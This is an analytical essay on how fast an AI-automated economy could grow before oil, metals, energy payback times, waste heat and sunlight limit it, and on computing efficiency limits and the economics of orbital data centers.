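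A fivefold stock would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, far more than the 1,500 billion that remain. Elsewhere, Binder says oil would last until the economy had grown fourfold. The two figures are compatible if the larger one leaves out transport and other everyday uses, since three more capital stocks at 500 billion barrels each would use up exactly what remains. Oil shale might add another 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost. If oil use doubled every year from today's 100 million barrels a day, the 1,500 billion would be gone in about five and a half years.

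Gas lasts longer than oil because people have used only 16 percent of the gas, compared with about half of the oil. At ten times today's capital stock, they would have used 88 percent of the gas, and wells would need three to four times as much equipment for each unit produced.

Nothing physical would stop an economy from burning enough coal to multiply the capital stock by ten, but the climate damage would be severe long before the coal ran out. Construction alone would take about 1.2 trillion tons. Burning that much would release roughly 2 trillion tons of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' central estimate is about 0.45°C of warming per trillion tons of carbon dioxide, so the planet would warm by about another 1°C. If other uses of coal grew in proportion, as they have historically, the warming would be nearly 3°C.

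Chemical companies can make liquid fuel from coal, so aircraft could keep flying after cheap crude oil runs out, but the process adds to emissions. A switch to electricity is the more likely response. It would slow the growth of Binder's economy far more than scarce metals do, from 79 percent a year to between 45 and 50 percent, with nuclear plants or with solar panels and four-hour batteries at projected 2030 costs.

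### Have materials ever capped growth?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that resource shortages are unlikely to stop an automated economy because they have never capped growth before. People got around shortages by using less, finding substitutes and improving mining. Copper since 1970 is a good example, as is the fall in most resource prices relative to wages.

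As evidence about much larger expansions, though, the record is short. World output has grown by four to five powers of ten in the past 10,000 years, and by perhaps two and a half since the Industrial Revolution. Suppose there is a cap somewhere and we know nothing about where, so that today could equally well be any point on the way to it, measured in powers of ten. After n powers of ten without reaching the cap, the chance of reaching it within the next m is

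$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

| Further growth | Chance of reaching the cap, counting 10,000 years (n = 4.5) | Counting only industrial growth (n = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 18% | 29% |
| Hundredfold | 31% | 44% |
| Thousandfold | 40% | 55% |

The formula is crude, but it shows how much we can infer from history. It would be mildly surprising to reach a cap within the next tenfold expansion, but not within the next thousandfold. The industrial column is probably the better guide for metals, since farming economies used very little of them.

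Scarce farmland kept most people poor for thousands of years, so the claim that resources have never capped output is also a weak description of the past. The claim is true by definition as long as output is still growing.

Raw materials have taken only a small part of spending, and the compute workers that speed up growth could also work in mines, so a defender can reply that the sceptic has to explain why materials would become a limit now. This argument is strong for copper, since more equipment produces more metal from 0.37 percent ore, but weak for crude oil, since no number of workers can extract barrels that aren't there. Weitzman's estimate that depletion costs about 1 percent of consumption doesn't strengthen the argument, because it was based on prices from 1994, when buyers expected ordinary growth.

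Economies have usually escaped past shortages by switching from a scarce material to a more plentiful one, as when coal replaced firewood. Similar switches are still possible, from copper to aluminum and from oil to sunlight or uranium. These switches depend heavily on electricity, so an economy that could expand its power supply fast enough could get around most of the shortages described here, at least until it had grown far beyond ten times its present size.

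## How fast energy supply could grow

A solar farm's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to build, including the energy used in mining, smelting and making the panels. For today's solar farms, this is about a year. If all the power went into building more solar farms, the power supply could double in a little over eight months. Much lighter equipment could in principle shorten the payback time to days.

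### From payback time to a growth rate

Suppose a power system delivers P watts, and building one more watt of capacity takes E joules. If all the power goes into expanding the system, it adds P/E watts every second, so its growth rate g is

$$g = \frac{P/E}{P} = \frac{1}{E}$$

E is in joules per watt, and a joule per watt is a second, so E equals the payback time T. An energy system that powers its own expansion can grow no faster than 1/T, so its doubling time is at least 0.69 × T. (Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so a rate of 1 a year means growing 2.7-fold in a year.) If people put only a fraction f of the power into expansion, the growth rate is f/T.

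### What solar power has done so far

Solar output rose by 30 percent in 2025 to 2,778 terawatt-hours, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). It was 256 terawatt-hours in 2015, so it has grown by an average of 27 percent a year and doubled about every three years. The world's total energy supply grew by only 1.7 percent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute (2026). At that rate, it would double in 41 years. The total passed 600 exajoules, or about 19 trillion watts on average, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy*.

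Solar supplied less than 2 percent of that total, but this share understates its contribution. According to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, perhaps two thirds of the energy in newly added fossil fuels becomes waste heat, whereas people can use almost all of a solar panel's electricity.

At an energy payback time of one year, the solar capacity behind 2025's increase took about as much energy to build as it produces in a year, or 636 terawatt-hours. That equals 23 percent of all solar output and 2 percent of the world's electricity. Solar power therefore grew at about a quarter of the limit set by its payback time, and the industry could have used several times as much energy for expansion if there had been enough demand for panels.

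BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts of new solar panels in 2026, down from 655 in 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA also expects a drop, of 14 percent, which would be the first in more than a decade. The main cause is China, which stopped paying fixed prices for new solar power in June 2025. In provinces that already had many panels, the midday price of electricity collapsed, and developers put off projects that no longer earned enough.

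Total solar capacity passed 3,000 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*, so even the lower forecast means growth of about 18 percent this year. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* that the IEA expects another 3,600 gigawatts by 2031, which would slightly more than double the total. Most analysts seriously underestimated solar growth for nearly two decades, so this forecast could also be too low.

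The slowdown comes from a lack of buyers at noon, not from a lack of energy or materials to make panels. Batteries can move some midday power to the evening. Ember estimates that batteries installed in 2025 could shift 14 percent of that year's new solar output, and that the figure could reach 34 percent in 2026 (Sánchez Molina, 2026, *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*). Compute workers would add demand at every hour, but running them at night would require far more storage than this.

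### A solar economy with today's technology

Binder has applied the same idea to every industry. The steel industry's payback time, for example, is how long it takes to make enough steel to build a second steel industry of the same size, including the steel in the machines that make its equipment. The industry with the longest payback time sets an upper limit on how fast the economy can grow.

The next table compares two hypothetical economies in which robots and compute do all the work and people reinvest all output. One runs on today's mix of fuels and the other on electricity from solar farms.

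| | Today's fuels | All-electric, with solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback time of machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time of iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback time of compute | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fastest growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Shortest doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

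(The rate of 1.15 is higher than the 79 percent a year in Binder's mining estimates because it leaves out buildings and equipment that only human workers need.)

With today's fuels, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at 41 days. After a switch to solar, electricity is by far the slowest industry to reproduce. Its payback time of 1.6 years limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy grows more slowly than that because it also has to build other things. Solar farms need steel and machinery, and the factories that make those need more power, so these industries have to expand together.

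Fossil fuels would therefore allow much faster growth for as long as they lasted and people accepted the damage to the climate. Even so, doubling every 17 months is about 16 times as fast as the world economy doubles when it grows 3 percent a year.

### Comparing solar with wind and nuclear power

Binder checked these results against published studies that add up the energy used to make each part of a power plant, which find a payback time of around a year for present-day energy systems. These studies usually count a plant's output as the fuel that a conventional power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. If conventional stations turn 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, a solar farm that takes a year to produce as much electricity as went into building it has a payback time of about five months by this convention. The longer figure is right for an all-electric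 economy, which has to make its panels with electricity.

Payback times also leave out how long a plant takes to build. If the energy goes in L years before the plant starts working, it has to come from a system that was smaller by a factor of e<sup>gL</sup>, so the fastest possible growth satisfies

$$g\,T\,e^{gL} = 1$$

If a nuclear plant and a solar farm each produce as much energy in a year as it took to build them, the solar farm allows faster growth because it takes less time to build. A nuclear plant that takes six years to build uses construction energy an average of three years before it starts up, which limits growth to 0.35 a year, or a doubling every two years. A solar farm that takes six months uses it an average of three months before starting up, so solar supply could double in about ten months. Long construction times are Binder's main reason for preferring solar to nuclear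 fission. Fusion plants would probably take even longer to build, and there are too few good sites for wind turbines and dams to power a much larger economy.

### Using fewer kilograms

To find out how short the payback time could become, Binder designed a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to build. The design starts with the energy needed to make each material. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning what is in the ground into a finished material, whatever the technology.

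| Material | Energy used today, megajoules per kilogram | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |

The left-hand figures include the fuel burned to generate electricity, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The best iron and aluminum producers use only about twice the minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Copper's minimum is below zero because the sulfur in its ore releases more energy as it oxidizes than is needed to free the metal. Mines still need a lot of energy to crush the rock.

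So engineers can't do much to reduce the energy needed to make each kilogram of material, but they can use far less material. Glass solar panels weigh more than 10 kilograms per square meter, mostly so that they can survive 25 years outdoors. If capacity doubles every few weeks, panels that old would be a negligible part of the total, and making them last so long would waste energy.

Binder's panel only has to last a year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. A machine unrolls it over the ground and fastens it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimeter is enough. One layer absorbs visible light and the other near-infrared. The plastic sheets account for about half of the 4.1 megajoules needed to make a square meter, and the perovskite for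 only 7 percent.

In a sunny place, each square meter receives an average of 200 watts over day and night. With 25 percent efficiency, and a further 20 percent lost to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 watts. The payback time of the panel alone is therefore

$$\frac{4.1 \text{ million joules}}{40 \text{ watts}} \approx 102{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.2 \text{ days}$$

Cables to collect the power and converters to raise its voltage bring this to 1.7 days.

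### Moving and storing the power

The sunniest land is often far from factories, so the energy used to build power lines matters much more than the energy used to make panels. A 500,000-volt line needs about 16 kilograms of metal per kilowatt carried over 1,000 kilometers, four fifths of it in steel towers. Without storage, adding a line of that length raises the time the system takes to generate the energy used to build it from 1.7 to 12.3 days.

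Storage is difficult because most batteries take much more energy to build than they can hold. A battery holds energy in chemical bonds, and making materials with those bonds takes energy. Binder reduces the problem by using iron ore, which is almost free. Charging turns the ore into iron, and letting the iron rust in air releases the energy. Such a battery still takes 3.8 units of energy to build for each unit it can deliver, and it loses about 45 percent of the energy put into it. Lithium-ion batteries lose only 10 to 15 percent but need roughly ten times as much material.

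Adding these batteries shortens the payback time over 1,000 kilometers from 12.3 to 10.4 days. Without storage, the line has to carry the peak at noon and then sits idle all night, so it needs about two and a half times as much conductor. Over 100 kilometers, the batteries add more time than they save in conductor, and the payback time rises from 2.7 to 4.8 days.

The panels account for less than two of the 10.4 days, the batteries for two, and the lines and converters for most of the rest. If factories made every material with the least energy thermodynamics allows, the total would fall to 3.4 days.

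### Adding the factories

Building factories also takes energy, which hardly matters when they run for decades. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so when growth is fast it has had little time to make up for that energy.

Binder estimates a breakeven time for each kind of factory, meaning how long it has to run before as much energy has gone into its products as went into building it. An aluminum smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build. In a year it makes 810 tons of aluminum, which take 62 terajoules to produce, so it breaks even after about 16 days. The average over all the factories, weighted by how much energy the system needs from each, is about 15 days. Growth at a rate g therefore raises the payback time by a factor of 1 + 15g, with g measured per day, and the fastest possible growth satisfies

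$$g = \frac{1}{10.4 \times (1 + 15g)}$$

The solution is about 5.4 percent a day. That is a doubling every 13 days, compared with about 7 if the factories cost nothing.

Delays lengthen the doubling time a little further. Smelters need about a day to turn ore into aluminum, refiners need a week for copper, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Binder assumes that robots could build most factories in two to three weeks and the hottest ones, such as aluminum smelters, in up to five. With these delays, the shortest doubling time is 16 days.

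| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, cables and converters, with the power used on the spot | 1.2 days |
| A 1,000-kilometer power line as well | 8.5 days |
| Batteries as well | 7.2 days |
| The factories that make all of this | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

The figures for the factories are the least certain in the design. Binder had the AI model Claude work out the lightest factory for each of 36 production steps and estimate how long robots would take to build it. Nobody has built any of them. But the result doesn't depend on very light factories. If they needed as much equipment per unit of output as today's industries use, the doubling time without delays would rise from 13 to 32 days.

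### Which elements would run short

The next table shows how many million tons of each element Binder's design would need at two scales, roughly 5 and 50 times today's energy use.

| Element | For 100 trillion watts | For 1,000 trillion watts | Reserves | Known resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | unknown |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | over 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 | unknown |
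| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | over 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 27,500 | 87,000 | over 260,000 |

Demand for cesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would exceed reserves before the system reaches 100 trillion watts. The oceans contain plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more. Cesium would be harder to find, so designers would probably need a perovskite without it. Demand for tin and nickel would exceed reserves between 100 and 1,000 trillion watts. At a doubling every 16 days, growing from today's energy use to 1,000 trillion watts would take about three months. No mining industry could open new deposits that quickly unless robots had greatly shortened the process.

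Binder concludes that copper would run short only once solar panels covered most of the world's land. This is true of the power system alone, which needs about 16 million tons of copper for a supply as large as today's. But the buildings, cables and machines that use the power contain far more. If they grew in proportion to the supply, the switch from copper to aluminum would have to come long before panels covered that much land.

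### How much rests on the unproven parts

Nobody makes perovskite panels of this kind on a large scale. The best laboratory cells with two perovskite layers convert 28 percent of sunlight into electricity, and Binder expects 22 to 25 percent from full panels. But the panels account for so little of the total energy that halving their efficiency would only raise the payback time from 10.4 to about 12 days.

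A shorter panel life would matter even less during the fastest growth. If panels failed after three months and capacity doubled every 16 days, only about a fiftieth of capacity would be that old at any time. One of the battery catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of a year, but replacing it with simpler catalysts would lower the share of energy the battery returns only from 55 to 50 percent.

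Panels that last only one year become a bigger nuisance once growth slows and people have to replace all of them every year. Replacing them would take about 3 percent of the energy they produce, compared with 4 percent for today's panels, which take a year to generate the energy used to make them and last 25 years. Waste would be a bigger problem, because a system of 100 trillion watts would discard well over 200 million tons of plastic film a year and contain about 6 million tons of lead. People would presumably switch to longer-lasting panels by then.

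The assumption of near-perfect coordination matters much more than the choice of panel. In the 16-day case, all the factories stand side by side and every part arrives when the next factory needs it. Binder finds that the doubling time is still about a month or less with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain. But the waits described earlier for turbines and grid connections last years. The table applies the delay formula to Binder's design, including its factories, and assumes that all the energy must be put in some time before the system starts working.

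| Delay between using the energy and getting power | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
| 1 month | 24 days |
| 1 year | 100 days |
| 5 years | 11 months |

With a payback time this short, permits and deliveries limit growth far more than factory efficiency does. In the bottom row, capacity can still double every year, but only if builders have about 44 times the existing capacity under construction at once.

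### When other industries are slower than energy

A doubling time of 16 days reflects only the limit set by energy. At that rate, lack of power would not slow an economy that could otherwise double every month, but whether any economy could double that fast remains open. Binder counts the energy needed to make the trucks and robots that install the system, but does not assess whether factories could produce trucks, robots and chips at that pace. These products have much longer supply chains than plastic film or steel towers, and Binder accepts that they might limit growth more than energy does.

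With today's production methods, heavy industry would limit growth even if energy were free. The maximum growth rate of Binder's automated economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to reproduce its machine tools and steel mills. It would take five and a half months to double, about ten times the doubling time that the solar design allows. To get close to a doubling every few weeks, engineers would have to redesign most of heavy industry as thoroughly as Binder has redesigned the solar farm.

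Living things show that much faster reproduction is physically possible. Some algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. But they can't generate electricity or send energy across a continent, and long-distance lines take up most of the energy in Binder's design. Very advanced nanotechnology might avoid the lines by using power where it is collected, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days in that case.

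An economy that started from today's industries would grow much more slowly at first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that once AI could do all human work, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The power industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment, for which it would have to compete with the makers of robots and chips. During the first doubling, generation would grow 19 percent a year, whereas electricity demand grew 3 percent in 2025. If solar panels supplied all the added electricity, builders would have to install about 8,000 gigawatts a year, 12 times as much as in 2025.

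## Waste heat and sunlight: the ceiling on Earth

Waste heat and sunlight limit how much energy people can use on Earth, however fast they build power plants. Using a hundred times as much energy as today, if it came from fuels or reactors, would heat the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add less heat, but covering all the land with them would supply only about 300 times today's energy use.

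### Why used energy ends as heat

A car's engine turns fuel into motion, and friction and air resistance turn the motion into heat. A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat on the spot. Some products, such as aluminum, hold part of the energy used to make them until they corrode, but this is a small part of all the energy people use. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, therefore count all of it as heat.

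The Earth radiates heat into space in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a 1 percent rise in that temperature (about 3°C) increases the heat it radiates by about 4 percent.

People use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square meters, so the heat comes to

$$Q = \frac{20 \text{ trillion watts}}{510 \text{ trillion m}^2} \approx 0.04 \text{ watts per square meter}$$

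Waste heat from human energy use now averages about 0.039 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square meter, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters to the climate today. A hundredfold rise in energy from fossil fuels, fission or fusion would bring waste heat to 3.9 watts per square meter, about the same as the extra heat trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

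Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with

$$\Delta T = T_0\left[\left(1 + \frac{4Q}{(1-A)\,S}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right]$$

where T<sub>0</sub> is today's average temperature of 288 kelvins (15°C), S is the 1,360 watts per square meter of sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, and A is the 30 percent of it that the Earth reflects.

| Energy use, if none of it is solar | Added heat, watts per m² | Warming by the formula |
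|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1°C |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 1.2°C |
| 1,000 times | 39 | 11°C |

The formula underestimates warming because it leaves out how the atmosphere responds. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Climate scientists' central estimate is that, with such effects included, 3.9 watts per square meter would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C.

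A thousandfold rise could be much worse than the table suggests. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that climate models show a runaway greenhouse effect if sunlight becomes 10 to 21 percent stronger. In a runaway, water vapor traps heat faster than the planet can shed it, and the oceans eventually evaporate. Using about 600 to 1,300 times today's energy would add the same amount of heat. The heat would harm living things much earlier. Balbi and Lingam cite studies in which rapid warming of 6°C could collapse global biodiversity, and 12°C would make large regions too hot for humans.

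Fusion would reach the waste-heat limit long before it ran out of fuel. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the deuterium in the oceans could release 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to supply a hundred times today's energy use for about 250 million years.

People could offset some of the heat by reflecting more sunlight, perhaps with particles in the upper atmosphere. Canceling 3.9 watts per square meter would mean reflecting about 1.6 percent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. That might be feasible, though it would have side effects, and people would have to keep doing it for as long as they used the energy. If energy use grew to a thousand times today's level, they would have to reflect about a sixth of that sunlight.

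### How much heat solar panels add

Solar panels use sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway. When someone uses the electricity, it turns into heat in a different place, but that part of the planet's heat isn't new. Panels add heat only because they are usually darker than the ground beneath them and so reflect less light back into space. The extra heat for each watt of electricity is about

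$$\frac{a_{\text{ground}} - a_{\text{panel}}}{\eta}$$

where each *a* is the fraction of light that the surface reflects and η is the fraction of sunlight that becomes electricity. Suppose the panels reflect 10 percent of the light and deliver 20 percent of it as electricity.

| Source of one watt of electricity | Heat added |
|---|---|
| Coal or nuclear power station | about 3 watts |
| Panels on bright desert sand that reflects 35% | 1.25 watts |
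| Panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.5 watts |
| Panels on ground as dark as the panels | almost none |

The top row is based on *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), which notes that a typical coal plant releases two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity and that nuclear plants are no better. Solar power therefore adds less heat than either, though its advantage is smallest in light-colored deserts, where solar farms would face the least local opposition. Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power's heating effect is at most 30 percent of the energy used, but this figure assumes perfectly efficient panels, and they call it a lower bound.

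### The most that sunlight could supply

In a sunny place, the plastic-film panels described in the last section would deliver an average of 40 watts per square meter. Covering all 149 million square kilometers of land with them would provide about 6,000 trillion watts, or 6 petawatts, which is 300 times the power people use now.

The physicist Tom Murphy reached a similar figure of 7 petawatts in *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math. He assumed that the Earth absorbs 70 percent of sunlight, that land covers 28 percent of the globe and that efficiency is 20 percent.

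Both figures are far above what people would want to build, because that many panels would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. Today's solar farms also have gaps between their rows and average only 11 watts per square meter, so covering all the land with them would provide about 80 times today's energy use. Covering only the Sahara with the better panels would provide about 18 times today's use. Floating panels could add more. A watt of electricity also does more useful work than a watt of fuel, so a hundredfold increase in electricity would support more than a hundredfold increase in useful work.

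Even solar power would reach the heat limit at this scale. If land reflects 20 percent of sunlight on average and solar panels reflect 10 percent, covering all land with panels would add almost 6 watts of heat per square meter, averaged over the globe. That is about one and a half times the effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Generating the same electricity in nuclear plants would add about 35 watts per square meter.

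Energy use on Earth could therefore grow about a hundredfold, or perhaps twice that with solar power, before the heat became as serious as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The thousandfold increase that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible looks too high. It would take 20 petawatts, over three times what solar panels covering all the land could supply. Generating that much power with reactors would risk a runaway greenhouse effect. Erdil and Besiroglu think fundamental physical limits are so far away that they are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century. But their examples, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy of computing, omit the planet's capacity to shed heat, which is a much closer limit.

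### Murphy's boiling planet

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy calculated what would happen if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century, which is close to its historical rate. After about 400 years, waste heat would equal the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and soon afterward the surface would reach the boiling point of water. Murphy uses this result as the first step in an argument that economic value must stop growing too.

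Murphy's formula is almost the same as Balbi and Lingam's, but it adds a fixed 33°C for the natural greenhouse effect. Under this formula, the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water when people use about 20,000 times as much energy as in 2000. That would be more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so it would have to come from something like fusion.

Murphy says this illustrates how absurd it is to extrapolate past growth and is not a prediction. He expects energy use to peak much earlier, possibly within decades, because fossil fuels will decline and the population will stop growing. That is less convincing for an economy that builds its own workers and runs them on sunlight. But the physics of the calculation doesn't depend on why energy use grows, and Abbot and Malani confirm its approximate result with better climate models. In their growth models, different plausible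 assumptions about population and invention mean the heat limit arrives within a few hundred years or never.

Curtis and Lugauer put Murphy's equation into a growth model in which heat damages production. If technology keeps improving, long-run output can grow only as fast as people reduce the heat released per unit of output. This result is sensible, but the model's dates are not credible. The model projects that waste heat will warm the planet by 1 to 2°C by 2100, whereas energy growth of 1.5 percent a year would add only a few hundredths of a degree by then.

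### Forecasts of an overheated planet

Several papers in 2026 apply this reasoning to AI and reach much earlier dates. Nachtrieb and Smith find that Earth's surface could reach boiling point in 67 years, which they call the Kelvin Limit. They assume that all human energy use will grow from now on by about 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of data centers' electricity use. If that growth rate applied only to data centers, starting from the 55 billion watts they drew in 2025, the date would be about 40 years later.

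Starting from a much lower level makes so little difference because the paper assumes that nothing slows the growth. At the end of the 67 years, people would be using 22,000 times as much energy as they do now, which is about two and a half times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons for growth to slow, such as rising electricity prices. They also recommend collecting solar power in space, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

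*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100°C. This is a fair criticism of using boiling as the limit, and it also applies to Murphy's calculation.

Two 2026 papers by William and Lei Zhu are more misleading. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* argues that heat will limit AI but doesn't say how much heat is too much. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* calculates that the Earth will reach 1.5°C above preindustrial levels in six and a half years. It estimates that this further 0.3°C of warming would take 1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, and divides that by the roughly 2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules the Earth now gains each year.

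Nearly all of Earth's yearly heat gain comes from sunlight, trapped by greenhouse gases, although they describe it as waste heat that the planet has failed to shed. All the energy that people use equals about 1/35 of the gain, and the electricity that data centers use equals about 1/12,500. The countdown is therefore a forecast of greenhouse warming and has almost nothing to do with computing.

Zhu and Zhu also say that unrestrained AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. AI's own heat could do this only if AI immediately began using an average of 10 to 20 times as much energy as all of humanity uses now. They are right that more computing means more heat unless chips improve.

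### Computing within a heat budget

Chips could become much more energy-efficient. A current rack of AI servers performs about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second on 120 kilowatts, according to van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. That is about 2.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit can be 0 or 1, and afterward it is always 0. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow this loss of disorder unless disorder increases somewhere else, so the computer has to release heat into its surroundings. The minimum is

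$$E = k\,T \ln 2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules at room temperature}$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy.

Each operation in the rack uses about 80 million times this minimum, but multiplying two numbers involves many bits. If a conventional circuit erases about a thousand bits per operation, the remaining gap is a factor of about 80,000, close to the 100,000 that Zhu and Zhu cite for individual logic gates. If computing per joule kept doubling every two years, chips would close the gap in about 33 years.

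Suppose people let computing release 100 trillion watts of heat, which would add 0.2 watts per square meter of Earth's surface. A compute worker doing office work uses an estimated 91 watts, as calculated earlier, so that much power would run 1.1 trillion of them, about 300 for every human worker today. If chips became 80,000 times more efficient, the same power would run almost 90 quadrillion.

In practice, chips would probably fall well short of this. Landauer's minimum applies to very slow operation, and fast, reliable switches need more energy. Removing the heat from the chip is also difficult. A reader's comment on DSHR's Blog cites a 2003 calculation that switches working at the minimum and packed as densely as possible would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimeter, compared with about 6,000 for the Sun's surface.

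Making chips colder doesn't avoid the limit. The minimum energy a computation needs falls with temperature, but a refrigerator then has to move the heat to warmer surroundings, and the energy this takes cancels the saving. Moving one joule of heat out of a quantum computer at 0.015 kelvins takes at least 20,000 joules. Zhu and Zhu conclude that quantum computers can't reduce the heat problem, but their conclusion ignores problems that such machines could solve in far fewer steps.

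Reversible computing could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, which applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so you can't always work out the inputs from the output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A computer made of such gates could work out an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backward to clear its memory without erasing any information.

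The drawbacks are extra steps, extra memory and slower operation. In typical designs, the heat from each step is proportional to the speed, so running at half the speed halves the heat per operation but takes twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time. This might be worthwhile in an economy with plenty of chips and a strict limit on heat, but today's AI chips don't work this way.

More efficient computing would do little to raise the heat limit on physical production. If each compute worker also needed 2,800 watts for furnaces, trucks and other machines, as in the earlier estimate for electric equipment, a heat budget of a hundred times today's energy use would support about 700 billion workers. Cutting the power each worker uses for computing from 91 watts to zero would add only about 3 percent more workers. The best steelmakers and aluminum smelters already use only about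 twice the minimum energy, so heat would limit the production of physical goods long before it limited computing.

### Moving computing into orbit

A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time. Each square meter of its panels receives about 1,300 watts, more than six times the average for a sunny place on the ground, and takes up no land. Most of the satellite's heat also goes into space. (Some still reaches the Earth, which fills almost 30 percent of the sky at an altitude of 650 kilometers.)

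Collecting energy in space relieves the heat limit only if people also use it there. Power beamed down from satellites to factories would heat the Earth just as fusion does. Computing is well suited to moving to space because it can send its results down as data.

Launching satellites also produces heat, and Zhu and Zhu are right that a satellite has to offset that heat. SpaceX's Starship rocket burns roughly 1,100 tons of methane per launch, which releases about 55 trillion joules. A 200-ton cargo that supplied 5 megawatts of computing would keep that much heat off the Earth in about four months, not counting the energy used to build it.

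In orbit there is no air or water to carry heat away from the chips, so radiators have to do all the cooling. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says AI chips can work at 370 kelvins (97°C). At that temperature an ideal surface radiates about 1,060 watts per square meter, and van Berkel considers such cooling plausible for a 100-kilowatt satellite. In a more detailed design from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described in *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), one megawatt of computing needs about 2,500 square meters of radiator and 5,600 of solar panels. Cooling is difficult mainly because of the weight it adds.

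Turyshev estimates a total of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, while Musk's plans assume 10. The difference greatly affects the number of launches and the cost.

| For one gigawatt of computing | At Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt | At 40 kg per kilowatt, within Turyshev's range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to launch | 10,000 tons | 40,000 tons |
| Starship launches, at 200 tons each | 50 | 200 |
| Launch cost at $200 per kg, the hope for Starship | $2 billion | $8 billion |
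| Launch cost at today's Falcon 9 price, about $3,400 per kg | $34 billion | $136 billion |

A one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, and its electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, according to van Berkel. Moving it to orbit for free sunlight would therefore save only about $3 billion in electricity over a satellite's life of around five years. Turyshev calculates that the combined cost of building and launching the satellites can be no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram if they are to compete with data centers on the ground. The case for orbit is stronger where companies can't get power or permits on the ground.

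Lighter designs could help. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes panels that combine solar cells, chips and a radiator in one sheet. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a 5-kilogram radiator that sheds about 2 kilowatts of heat.

Satellites would be better at running AI models than at training the largest ones. Training requires thousands of machines to exchange data constantly, and satellites would do this by laser with their nearest neighbors. In van Berkel's flat grid of 8,000 satellites, only about 89 links connect one half to the other, compared with at least 4,000 in a data center on the ground. Compute workers mostly need to run trained models, so having few links is less of a problem for them, unless their work involves sending a lot of data to and from the ground.

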